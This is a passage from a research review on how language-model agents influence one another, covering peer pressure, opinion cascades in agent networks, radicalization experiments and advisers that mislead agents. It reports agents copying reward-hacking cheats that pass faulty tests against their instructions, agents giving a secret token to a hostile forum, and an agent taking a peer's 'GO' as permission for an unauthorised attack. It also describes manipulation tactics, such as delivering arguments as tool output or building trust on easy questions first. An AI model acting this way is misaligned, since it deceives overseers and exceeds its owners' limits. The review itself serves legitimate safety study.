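In Laustsen and colleagues' tests of four models on three tasks, models that labeled texts more consistently tended to yield more (a rank correlation of 0.61), although twelve data points are too few to establish a general rule. Gemma 27B, the easiest model to persuade, gave the same label in all ten repetitions for at least 97% of the texts in each task. GPT-OSS was the hardest to persuade in the sarcasm task, where its labels varied across repetitions for 58% of the remarks.

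Consistency may be a poor sign of how well supported an answer is. In the sarcasm task, Gemma chose one particular label every time for 92% of the remarks, though the two labels were about equally common in the data. Its consistency came partly from a habit of choosing that label. Doubt that a model expresses in words may be more informative. Nikeghbal and colleagues found that models were more likely to change first answers that contained more hedging.

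Seeing its own earlier writing can also make a model harder to persuade. When Laustsen and colleagues removed Qwen 72B's own first answer from the prompt, Llama 70B's influence on it in the sarcasm task rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Removing both models' explanations but keeping their labels raised it to 0.53. Llama 70B was about as persuadable without its earlier answer as with it. Depending on the model, an agent could therefore lose much of its resistance to persuasion if its software discards its notes between steps.

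A model's explanations also affected how persuasive it was. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words, while Llama 70B's averaged 7 and often gave no reason. When the researchers swapped the two models' answers and explanations, so that each model read its own as the peer's, both still gave more weight to what GPT-OSS had written.

Backfire occurred in about 15% of cases for sarcasm, 12% for common sense and 7% for sentiment, and in more than 40% for some pairs. It could appear only where a model's first-round labels had varied, because a model that always gave the same label could not become surer. With ten repetitions, some of the small reversals may be due to chance, but chance can't explain Qwen 72B's average backfiring score of −0.41 on common-sense questions. Smaller peers caused stronger backfire, perhaps because a poor argument for an answer suggests that no good argument for it exists.

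### The conflict over size

Larger models had no consistent advantage in Laustsen and colleagues' experiment. When small and large models from the same family argued, the small Gemma and Llama models influenced the large ones at least as much as the reverse, but the small Qwen model had less influence than the large one. In these pairings, small models were also about as hard to persuade as large ones.

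*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models were more resistant to peer pressure. Its benchmark, KAIROS, is a quiz in which simulated peers support or oppose the model's answer. Qwen2.5 kept 67% of its right answers at 3 billion parameters and 74% at 14 billion. Llama kept 64% at 3 billion and 68% at 8 billion. These averages include questions on which the peers supported the model, so the models kept a smaller share of their right answers when peers opposed them.

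The two studies may conflict because they count different things as yielding. Song and colleagues measured how often models gave up right answers, and a larger model may keep more of them because it knows more. Laustsen and colleagues counted every move towards the peer, including useful corrections, and extra knowledge helps little in judging whether a short remark is sarcastic. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it doesn't obviously explain the results on the common-sense questions.

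Comparisons between families are even less reliable. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, the average flip rate over arguments of different lengths fell from 64% to 39% to 18% as the Qwen models grew from 4 to 9 to 35 billion weights. But Llama 70B flipped 76% of the time, nearly twice as often as the 9-billion-weight Qwen model. Size is also ambiguous within the Qwen family. Judging by the "35b-a3b" at the end of its name, the largest model uses only about 3 billion of its weights at each step, fewer than the smallest model uses.

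A model can also resist persuasion in one experiment and give in easily in another. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Qwen3.5 4B gave in to its peers 8% of the time, compared with 39% for a newer Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. But in *Who Flips?*, Qwen3.5 4B abandoned most of its right answers. The two experiments used different questions and forms of pressure, so neither result alone shows how easy the model is to persuade in general.

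Past agreement also affects how readily a model yields to a peer. KAIROS varied how often peers had agreed with the model in earlier rounds, from never to always. When peers backed a plausible wrong answer, Qwen2.5 14B kept 67.5% of its right answers if the peers had never agreed with it before and 54.0% if they always had. An AI agent could exploit this by agreeing with another agent on easy questions before misleading it on a hard one.

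### Thinking before answering and thinking aloud

Many recent models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before answering. In *Disagreements in Reasoning*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had ten versions of seven models try to persuade each other, including three models with thinking mode both on and off. One version first answered a factual question correctly, and another then argued for a wrong answer.

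Turning on thinking mode in the model being persuaded made it adopt the wrong answer less often. The rate fell by about 8 percentage points on average when the persuader sent only its argument, and by about 30 points when the persuader also sent its thinking. Telling ordinary models to think step by step helped only slightly.

In one comparison, adding the persuader model's thinking to its message raised its success rate from 46.3% to 65.8%. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the coherence of the reasoning, but another of their results suggests that most of the gain came from length. Replacing the thinking with meaningless padding of the same length gave a success rate of 62.3%, so padding alone produced 16 of the 19.5 points. The content of the thinking could also hurt, since mismatched thinking from another model lowered the success rate to 32.4%, well below the 46.3% for the argument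 alone.

Longer arguments don't persuade every model more often. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, one-sentence arguments flipped 48% of answers on average, and ten-sentence arguments flipped 50%. The longer arguments flipped the two smaller Qwen models about 10 percentage points more often, but flipped the most stable models slightly less often. A model that can find faults in an argument may find more of them in a longer one.

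### More than one attempt

A persuader that fails at first can answer the audience's objections and try again. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) gave persuaders either one message or up to four. The audience rated its agreement with a claim from 1 to 5, and the researchers measured how far it moved as a fraction of how far it could have moved. A model that went from 2 to 4, when it could have gone to 5, scored 2/3.

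On matters of opinion, further messages generally increased persuasion, but most persuaders had their largest effect with the first or second message. GPT-4o was the most resistant audience after one message, but after several it was easier to persuade than the smaller GPT-4o mini. On false factual claims, both were far more resistant than the other models. A test with one message on one kind of claim may therefore be a poor predictor of how an agent will cope with a long negotiation.

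Persuasion is also harder to measure in long conversations. On false claims, the audience's agreement rose during the conversation, then fell when the researchers restated the claim and asked for a final rating. Bozdag and colleagues think that in some cases the audience had persuaded the persuader, so its high rating reflected agreement with the persuader's new position instead of the original claim. Llama 3.1 8B also gave unreliable ratings. Its first rating matched its most common rating over five repetitions only 16% of the time, so some of its apparent persuasion could be noise.

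### Distant views and lone allies

The first of Wang and Koch's three studies had each model read an argument for a position one to six points from its own on the seven-point scale. It used the same models and moral dilemmas as the study of source labels. When the position was at most two points away, the models typically closed 30–50% of the gap. When it was at least four points away, they closed 7–24%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never adopted the advocated position in 157 trials at the longer distances.

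An extreme argument may still move a model about as far as a moderate one. A model that closes 40% of a two-point gap moves 0.8 points, and one that closes 15% of a five-point gap moves 0.75. The pattern was weaker on factual questions. In a small test with 17 items, distance had no clear effect in three of four models.

In their third study, the researchers put each of seven models into discussions with three copies of itself and assigned the copies to support or oppose the model's first answer. The table shows how the probability of that answer changed after the discussion for four of the models.

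| Model | Three supporters | One supporter, two opponents | Three opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | +0.17 | +0.31 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | +0.32 | +0.39 | +0.25 |
| Phi-4 | +0.25 | −0.09 | −0.36 |

Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5 7B lost confidence with each added opponent. The five more capable models held their position as long as one peer supported them, and three of them became most confident when that supporter was outnumbered. The study had no condition without discussion, so some of the increases in confidence may come from going over the dilemma again. Losing the last ally had a clearer effect, lowering the probability by 0.42 for GPT-4o. Wang and Koch note that their more capable models are also mostly newer, so the difference could come from recent training methods instead of capability.

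Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026) found in *Not Just RLHF* that an ally also helps a model keep its correct answer on factual questions. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 400 humanities questions that it answered correctly with high confidence. When three other models all argued for the same wrong answer, it switched 76% of the time. One peer arguing for the right answer cut the rate of switching by 54 to 73 percentage points, depending on how the messages reached the model.

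Three anonymous arguments for the wrong answer flipped 36% of the model's answers, about as many as one emphatic claim by a user did. When the researchers added a sentence stating that all three perspectives agreed, the rate rose to 81%. Naming the models that had written the arguments did not raise it further. The claim of agreement was true here, but an agent could easily make the same claim falsely.

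The effect also depended on where the software put the messages. The same arguments flipped about 98% of answers when they were presented as tool output or as the model's own earlier replies. Even deliberately weak arguments worked at least 93% of the time in those positions, compared with 30% in the user's turn. This is a concern for multi-agent systems, where agents often receive each other's work as tool output.

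### Inside the model

Models usually explain why they changed their minds, but the explanation may come after the decision. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model exchange answers and reasons. When a copy changed its answer, they tested what it would say if forced to answer straight after reading its peers' messages, before it could write any reasoning. Control copies went through the same number of rounds without seeing each other's messages. The table shows how often the forced answer matched the new answer the model went on to give.

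| Model | After reading peers | Without peers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two-thirds of these changes, the reasoning the model wrote after reading its peers therefore came too late to cause the switch. An owner who reads an agent's transcript to find out why it changed course may find a justification written after the fact instead of the cause.

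The peers' reasoning did have an effect. For Qwen, a peer's answer alone multiplied the odds of that answer over the model's own by about 1.8. The peer's reasoning with the final answer line removed multiplied them by about 3.7, although such reasoning usually makes the answer obvious anyway.

These results partly conflict with the finding that thinking makes models more resistant. When forced to answer early, 97–99% of the models that kept their answer already gave that same answer. If reasoning often kept models from accepting a peer's bad argument, many of them should have given a different answer at that point. The thinking modes that Zhao and colleagues tested come from special training, which may explain the difference, but no experiment has tested this directly.

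Kumarappan and Mujoo looked for where in Llama 3.1 8B the peers' arguments affect the answer. The model processes text through 32 layers, each of which updates the internal numbers that lead to its answer. The researchers recorded these numbers when the model answered alone, then copied them into a run where it had read its peers' arguments. Copying them at layer 18 or later restored 96% of the probability that the right answer had lost. The later layers could still draw on the peers' arguments but barely used them, so the arguments had mostly affected the answer by layer 18.

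Peers' messages influence a model mainly through attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier parts of its text. When Batra and colleagues blocked attention to those messages, the influence disappeared in Llama and Gemma. About a fifth remained in Qwen, because most of its layers carry earlier text forward by another route that the researchers couldn't block. All of these models are small, and nobody has traced the influence this way in the large commercial ones.

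### Does training to please users carry over to peers?

Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that when training rewards models for pleasing users with cooperative answers, it may also teach them to defer to other views in the prompt, including those of other models.

Kumarappan and Mujoo tested the idea by comparing chat models with their base models, which are trained only to predict text, not to please anyone. Across four model families and three kinds of pressure, the base model abandoned right answers at least as often as the chat model in 10 of the 12 comparisons. This makes sense for a text predictor, because a document in which three passages argue for answer A will probably go on to give A.

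The result is strong evidence that models can yield to peers without being trained to please users, but weaker evidence that such training has no effect. A base model becomes a chat model by learning to imitate good answers as well as by training on rewards, and one step could reduce yielding while another increases it. Kumarappan and Mujoo cite a mathematical analysis in which training on human preferences amplifies a tendency already present in the base model. They also found that peer pressure in Llama 3.1 8B mostly suppressed the internal features the model used when answering alone, and they saw no sign of a separate mechanism for agreeing.

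Other evidence shows that training can make a model either more or less likely to yield. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that further training meant to make models' answers more consistent increased sycophancy by 19.8% in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but left it almost unchanged in the chat version, so the earlier chat training seems to have protected against the increase. Song and colleagues, by contrast, trained chat models on the correct answers to quizzes with peers, and the share of right answers the models kept under peer influence then fell by about 16 percentage points. That training did not reward the models for pleasing a user.

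In Wang and Koch's study on source labels, the newer GPT models yielded less than GPT-4o to both the user and another AI. A single cause could explain both differences, such as less sycophantic training or greater capability. The most direct test would be to train several copies of one base model that differ only in how much they are rewarded for agreeing with users. Until someone does that, the base-model results better support the explanation that ordinary text prediction makes models yield to peers in the first place, and that later training affects how much they yield.

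## How influence spreads through groups of agents

A model that yields to a peer may then repeat the peer's view to others. A *cascade* is a change of view that passes from agent to agent this way, affecting agents that never read the first message. How far it spreads depends on how easily each agent yields and whose messages each agent can read.

In a hypothetical example, one agent disagrees with eight others. Each dissenting message that an agent reads has a 50% chance of converting it, however many it has already read. Only the dissenter speaks in the first round. In the second round, the dissenter and the converts speak.

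| Who reads whom | Average converts after round 1 | Average converts after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All eight read only the dissenter | 4 | 6 |
| All eight read the dissenter and one another | 4 | 7.7 |
| Four read only the dissenter, and the other four read only those four | 2 | 5.7 |
| A chain, in which each agent reads only the one before it | 0.5 | 1 |

When every agent reads every other agent, one that wasn't persuaded in the first round typically reads five dissenting messages in the second and has a 1 in 32 chance of resisting them all. But only the last two rows contain a cascade, because every agent in the first two rows reads the dissenter's message. In the third row, 2.7 of the 5.7 converts never read it.

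### Tipping points

Unlike the agents in the example, real models don't respond to each message separately. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, told a model that it had previously answered yes or no to a question, and that a certain share of its ten peers had answered the opposite. They then asked for its final answer. The model almost never switched when few peers disagreed, but the rate of switching rose steeply towards 100% over a fairly narrow range of disagreement. The tipping point is the level of disagreement at which the model switches half the time.

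Tipping points varied with the model, the wording of the question and the direction of the switch. Gemini 1.5 Flash generally needed more than 70% of its peers to disagree before it switched its answer. GPT-4o mini switched when 40–50% disagreed, so it could abandon an answer that most of its peers shared. The table shows Gemini's tipping points for questions about green energy.

| What the question asked about | From yes to no | From no to yes |
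|---|---|---|
| Values ("Do you value...") | 85% | 63% |
| Beliefs | 69% | 68% |
| Feelings | 63% | 93% |
| Opinions | 80% | 62% |
| Intentions | 77% | 84% |

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert interpret these differences as two opposite hierarchies of commitment, but there may be a simpler explanation. The researchers assigned the "previous" answer, so the model had never given it. If Gemini would normally deny having positive feelings about green energy, peers who say no are only pushing it back to its usual answer, and a low tipping point in that direction is weak evidence that it yields to peer pressure.

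The researchers also put 100 Gemini agents into ten different networks and asked them whether they felt positive about green energy because of its financial benefits. When 20 agents started with yes and 80 with no, the majority view won in every run, within four or five rounds on average. When 20 started with no and 80 with yes, the result depended on the network. The minority view survived in every run of the fully connected network, where all the agents could read one another. In a lattice, where agents read only their nearest neighbours, the group always reached agreement, after about five rounds.

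The tipping points probably explain this. For that question, agents switched from yes to no at 55% disagreement and from no to yes at 95%. In the fully connected network, every agent in the minority faced about 80% disagreement, which is enough to convert an agent that says yes but not one that says no. In a lattice, some agents that say no have, by chance, almost no neighbours who agree with them. These agents can switch first, which leaves nearby minority agents more isolated.

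The prompts described the others only as "peers", without saying whether they were people or AI systems, so these tipping points can't show which of the two has more influence.

### Groups of different models

Many of these simulations use copies of one model, which tend to agree from the start. Savcisens, Dies and colleagues compared such groups with groups that mixed different models in *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026). The 48 agents in each network judged 20 statements about what drugs treat, such as "Terbutaline is indicated for the treatment of asthma". In each of ten rounds, an agent received a summary of its neighbours' views and job titles, then judged the statement again.

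Savcisens and colleagues measured consensus as the share of agents with the most common view. When every agent ran on the same general-purpose Llama model and had a random job title, consensus rose by 0.03–0.04. When the group also included models with extra training in fields such as medicine, chemistry and cybersecurity, it rose by 0.17–0.19. In a July 2026 abstract, they wrote that specialists more than doubled the shift in consensus. The current version of the paper, with twice as many simulations, no longer uses that phrase.

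The comparison between groups with specialists and groups of identical models is weaker evidence of the specialists' persuasiveness than it seems. In 65% of the runs with identical models and random job titles, all the agents agreed at the start, so consensus couldn't rise. The groups with specialists began with an average consensus of about 0.70 and still ended below the level of the identical models. Specialists seem to have produced a larger shift mainly by bringing disagreement into the group. Some agents had consistently more influence than others, but differences between agents accounted for less than 6% of the variation in influence.

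Giving specialists job titles that matched their training had no detectable effect on consensus. The titles, such as "clinical physician", sound human, but no condition in the experiment presented the same neighbours as AI systems. Savcisens and colleagues describe adding people to the network as a natural next step.

### Direct and relayed persuasion

Unlike those two experiments, *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* tested agents that tried to win the others over. In a simulated social network, either one agent argued for a policy statement or two agents argued for opposite sides. The other agents could post, comment, repost and like. After each of ten rounds, the researchers measured every agent's support for the statement on a scale from 0 to 1. They did 4,400 runs, using 55 statements, four models from OpenAI and Google, and five networks of 18 to 42 agents copied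 from real Twitter groups.

With one persuader, 69–83% of agents in the four sparser networks moved at least 0.10 towards its position, depending on the model, but only 22–52% did in the densest network. This is the opposite of the invented example, where more connections meant more converts. In a real feed, however, the persuader's posts compete for space with everyone else's, and an agent that reads many undecided neighbours may have more reason to keep its current position.

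With two opposing persuaders, the agents' average views ended much closer to the answer the model gives without any context. Opposition therefore seems to let agents return to the model's default opinion. But with GPT-4o, the views of 58% of agents began near neutral and swung back and forth, about three times as many as with one persuader.

The researchers then estimated how much of the movement came directly from the persuaders and how much came through other agents who repeated their positions. Over a typical run with two persuaders, direct exposure was associated with a shift of 0.16–0.26 towards the supporter of the statement and 0.22–0.32 towards the opponent. Relayed exposure to the opponent's position was associated with a shift of only 0.015–0.053, and relayed exposure to the supporter's position with an even smaller one.

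By these estimates, cascades contributed to persuasion but were not its main cause, despite the paper's title. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, one relayed message from the opponent's side had about as much effect as one direct message. The estimates are correlations, because the researchers did not randomly assign which messages each agent read. With a single persuader, even direct exposure was not consistently related to movement, although most agents in the sparser networks moved. Perhaps nearly all of them read the persuader's messages so often that their exposure varied too little to show a relation.

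A person reading the agents' posts would probably miss such a cascade, because agents said they had reversed their views in fewer than one message in 500. The experiment had no human persuaders, and the researchers did not compare its results with data on how people persuade one another.

### How cheating spreads

Agents can also pick up behaviour from one another without any argument. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) studied whether coding agents learn to cheat from other agents' work. *Reward hacking* means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments, Vaid gave 20,111 agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or stop and report the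 problem.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted, with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. A single accepted cheat in the record was usually enough to lead agents who saw it to cheat. Of the agents who saw any accepted cheats, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

| Model | No accepted cheats in the record | One | Three |
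|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it had an accepted cheat in view.

The high starting rate of cheating for Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, seems to come from a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and in teams without it, 4 of 68 did. Some of what looks like group influence can therefore come from how the software describes the rules.

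Vaid suggests that a teammate's cheat spreads because the accepted label works as permission and because the code shows how to do it. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, although the code was the same, which supports the first reason. The high rate of copying that remained supports the second. So does another experiment, in which an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them cheated anyway.

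One comparison comes close to testing human against AI authorship. Agents copied cheats that other agents had written in 48 of 84 cases, and cheats that the experimenters had written in 11 of 84. But the code was not the same, and the experimenters' cheats may have been cruder or more obviously against the rules, so the result doesn't show that agents prefer to copy AI systems. Vaid did not test what happens when the record attributes identical code to a person.

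Vaid varied whether the record presented a cheat as a teammate's work or as the agent's own earlier attempt. All 84 agents copied the cheat when it was presented as a teammate's, and 72 of 84 copied it when it was presented as their own. Wang and Koch found the reverse with moral dilemmas, where models gave more weight to their own earlier answers than to another AI's. A teammate's accepted solution may have more influence in coding because it looks like independent evidence that the method works.

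### Cheating in larger networks

To test how far cheating would spread from a single agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which could read the previous round's code from six neighbours. The code was not labelled as accepted or rejected. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the remaining 191, those with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over four rounds when the honest agents posted no warnings.

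The planted cheater can't have caused most of the early cheating. At a rate of 11%, about 21 agents per network cheated, but only six could read the planted cheater's code in that first round. A follow-up experiment points to another cause. Among agents who saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none of those who saw an empty record. Agents can apparently infer from honest failures that honest work won't pass. Cheating also depends on the problem, since none of the networks' 3,055 submissions on a second problem was a cheat.

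Cheating has also spread without anyone planting it. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 open mathematical problems. One agent found a flaw in the system that checked solutions. The exploit spread through a shared library of successful submissions, and later through messages between agents. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted it under competitive pressure, while others objected.

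Outside controlled experiments, it is hard to tell whether agents influenced one another or already shared an inclination. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents organised themselves into teams and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board in such an incident unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have helped them cheat more than it persuaded them to. Vaid's experiments avoid this problem by controlling which agents see a cheat.

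AE Studio, an alignment research company, tested a more direct kind of pressure. According to TechRadar's *Study finds AI agents will share secrets*, coding agents had to repair a program while guarding a secret token. A forum of other agents had the solution but asked newcomers to hand over the token and run a script. The agents gave up the token in 15% of 181 trials and ran the script in 24%. On ordinary forums the figures were 2% and 0%. TechRadar does not describe the ordinary forums as human ones, so the gap could come from what the agents had to do to join rather than who was asking.

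### Carrying over to later tasks

Influence matters more if it outlasts the task in which it began. After Vaid's agents had seen an accepted cheat, they worked on a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record. On the second problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat, and 32% if the first agent's record had been empty. The lasting effect therefore depended mostly on the earlier conversation remaining in the context.

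Those two tasks were similar, but Jeong and colleagues tested whether persuasion on one subject changes how an agent does unrelated work. They had one model write arguments against another model's position on a controversial topic, such as online privacy. The second model then wrote a program or researched a question on the web. For comparison, other agents had either a neutral conversation with the same structure or no added conversation. The table gives averages for GPT-4.1 nano.

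| Measure | No added conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on web research | 83 seconds | 61 seconds | 96 seconds |
| Websites visited | 2.47 | 2.08 | 2.42 |
| Time on coding | 21 seconds | 51 seconds | 25 seconds |

Jeong and colleagues emphasise the difference between the last two columns. Compared with the neutral conversation, persuasion increased the time spent on web research by 56% and the number of websites by 16.3%. But on all three measures, agents that had read a persuasive argument behaved much like agents that had read nothing. The agents given the neutral conversation differed from both groups, so the results may reflect the effect of that conversation more than the effect of persuasion.

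Two other results make it doubtful that a change of view caused the difference. Web activity increased about as much in agents that kept their original position as in those that changed it. The combinations of character and persuasive tactic that produced the most lasting changes of view did not reliably produce larger changes in behaviour.

A separate test gives somewhat better evidence that a stated position can affect unrelated work. Just before the task, the researchers told the agent that it believed or disbelieved a claim. Agents told that they believed it made 3.2 web searches on average, compared with 4.4 for those told that they disbelieved it. The researchers had not tried to persuade these agents, however, and have no firm explanation for the difference. AI systems wrote all of the persuasive text in the main experiment, so the experiment provides no evidence on whether a person's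 arguments would carry over more or less.

### Pushing another agent to extremes

A persuader may also want an agent to hold its existing view more strongly. Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, using 30-turn conversations between two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. One copy played one of 3,309 characters, each based on a respondent to the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans. The other copy tried to make the character's view more extreme.

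In some conversations the influencer promoted a belief the character already considered important, such as the value of spending time outdoors, and in others a trivial one, such as the claim that mountains are more inspiring than beaches. In the control conversations it discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the character how important the belief was and how it felt about supporters and opponents. They also asked how much money and time it would give, whether it would join a protest that might turn violent, and whether it would go to war for the belief.

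Both kinds of influence raised all six measures above their levels in the control conversations, and targeting an important belief had the larger effect. Most of the increase came early in the conversation. A second model, Qwen3 8B, gave similar results. Even when the researchers told the influencer to use only flattery or only emotional support, its target became more extreme than in the control conversations.

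It is harder to say what had changed in the model. The influencer's instructions set its commitment to the belief at 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month, while the control's set both at zero. If the influencer mentioned its own commitment, a character that only matched its partner's enthusiasm would produce higher numbers. A willingness to go to war over the benefits of fresh air also looks more like an exaggerated performance than a conviction.

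Seckin and colleagues tried to rule out mere agreeableness by asking about a second belief related to the important one. Support for it also rose, while support for the trivial belief stayed low, which shows that the model didn't just give higher answers to every question. But the model had chosen the second belief because it followed from the first, so a model consistently playing an enthusiast would endorse both.

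The researchers say the study concerns the vulnerability of AI agents, not of people. Because the targets were playing people, the study also doesn't show how the same model would respond in its default character. The result is most relevant to agents that people set up to imitate them by putting their own opinions and tastes in the instructions. Since every influencer was an AI system, the study can't show whether a human extremist would have done better or worse.

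### Groups of people and agents

Outside the laboratory, many agents will receive messages from both people and other agents. *Agents of Chaos* describes such a group. The researchers gave each agent an owner, an email account and persistent storage, and put the agents on a private Discord server, where they interacted with their owners, other people and one another. Northeastern University reports that people exploited the agents' helpfulness and responsiveness to distress. The agents also taught each other skills and warned each other about researchers impersonating their owners.

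These case studies show what can go wrong. Neither they nor the other studies in this section compare how readily agents yield to the same message from a person and from another agent. But the warnings show that influence between agents can help them resist people, which an experiment with only one persuader and one audience would miss.

Training may also change how persuadable models are by other AI systems relative to humans. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them tools to send messages, and encourages them to reach goals together. Such training might make a model more receptive to AI peers in general, or it might teach the model to check their work. Most of the models in these experiments are too old to show which effect this training has.

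In a mixed group, the number of messages could matter more than any preference for one kind of source. Suppose a message from a person has a 20% chance of changing an agent's answer and a message from another agent has a 5% chance. If two people and 20 agents each send one message, and each message works independently, the chances that at least one succeeds are

> people: 1 − 0.80² = 36%
>
> agents: 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

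In this example, a message from a person is four times as persuasive to the agent as a message from another AI system, but the other agents together are more likely to change its answer.

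## When an agent should change its mind, and whether that can be trained

The obvious way to keep agents from being misled by others is to make them harder to persuade. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face. One agent had written in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and ran the code, which an agent that ignored its peers would not have done.

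An agent that never yields would also have ignored a colleague who pointed out a bug, or an owner who said it was editing the wrong file. It can't learn anything from a discussion, and people can't correct it by talking to it. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, warn that training models to resist persuasion could make them harder to control.

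An agent needs *vigilance*, the ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. A single persuadability score can't measure it. Suppose two agents each receive 100 pieces of advice that they would not otherwise have acted on, and half of them are right.

| | Followed | Not followed |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice (50 messages) | Agent A: 45, agent B: 25 | Agent A: 5, agent B: 25 |
| Wrong advice (50 messages) | Agent A: 5, agent B: 25 | Agent A: 45, agent B: 25 |

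The agents are equally persuadable, but A makes 45 improvements and 5 mistakes, while B makes 25 of each. An agent that ignored every message would be the least persuadable, but it would miss all 50 improvements.

### Good and bad advisers

Robinson and colleagues measured vigilance with tasks built from real scams, malware sites and software flaws. In four web tasks, an agent had to follow links to a safe download of a video game without landing on a virus. In ten shopping tasks, it looked for the best listing for an item while avoiding a scam. In ten coding tasks, it chose among four proposed changes to a program, only one of which fixed a security flaw.

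The agents ran on Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Claude Opus 4.8. The adviser, GPT-5, had the correct solution and was instructed either to help or to mislead. It sent a suggestion before every decision. The agents' instructions mentioned only suggestions from an external adviser. The table shows success rates averaged over the six models.

| Task | No adviser | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
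|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 79% | 29% | 83% |
| Shopping | 68% | 22% | 92% |
| Coding | 67% | 41% | 98% |
| Average | 71% | 31% | 91% |

Being good at a task gave agents little protection against misleading advice, since their success without an adviser was only weakly related to their success with a misleading one. With a misleading adviser, Claude Opus 4.8's success rate fell by 10 points in coding but by 75 on web tasks, all of which it failed.

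The agents could usually recognise bad advice when asked about it. Asked to rate each suggested action from −1 (works against the goal) to 1 (the best possible step), they gave misleading suggestions an average of −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. Robinson and colleagues conclude that the agents trusted the adviser naively, perhaps because developers train models to satisfy users. The rating question may instead have made the models carry out an evaluation they otherwise skipped. If so, software can add the missing step.

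The researchers' *vigilance harness* uses three separate queries to decide whether the agent should follow an adviser. One extracts the action the adviser recommends, another rates that action without seeing the adviser's message, and the last asks what the agent would do without advice. The harness also keeps a trust score for the adviser and an estimate of the agent's own skill, both between 0 and 1. When the adviser's action differs from the agent's own choice, the harness follows the adviser only if trust is higher than skill. A simpler remedy was to warn the agent in the prompt that the suggestion could be helpful or manipulative.

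| | Misleading adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 31% | 91% |
| Warning | 49% | 76% |
| Vigilance harness | 67% | 74% |

With either remedy, agents lost most of the benefit of good advice. If half the advisers were helpful, the average success rate would be 61% with no remedy, 62% with the warning, 70% with the harness and 71% if agents ignored the adviser. If more than about two-thirds of the advisers were helpful, agents with no remedy would do better than agents with the harness.

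The harness's arithmetic explains why it was so cautious. If trust starts at 0.5 and the first suggestion gets a positive rating *v*, the published formulas reduce to

> trust = 0.5 + *v*²/4

An agent with a skill estimate of 0.7 therefore follows a suggestion only if it rates the suggestion above about 0.89. Trust can't exceed 0.75 after one suggestion, and the shopping and coding tasks involve only one decision. With the skill estimate fixed at 0.8, agents given helpful advice succeeded in those tasks about 70% of the time, almost the same as with no adviser. At 0.2, the harness always followed the advice, so the agents succeeded every time with helpful advice and never with misleading advice. A longer record would give the harness more evidence about whether to trust an adviser.

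The harness also depends on accurate ratings. In Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, the models rated bad moves less accurately, and the simple warning protected them better than the harness did.

### Whether discussion makes models more accurate

Agents can also mislead one another unintentionally. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten different three-agent combinations of GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The agents answered separately, then revised their answers twice after reading one another's reasoning. The study compared each group's majority vote before and after the revisions.

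Accuracy fell in all ten groups on commonsense questions, in seven on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) and in four on school mathematics. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral models. The largest gain was also on MMLU, from 58% to 63%, in the group with one of each model. Many of the other changes were small enough to be due to chance. More agents changed from a right answer to a wrong one than from wrong to right.

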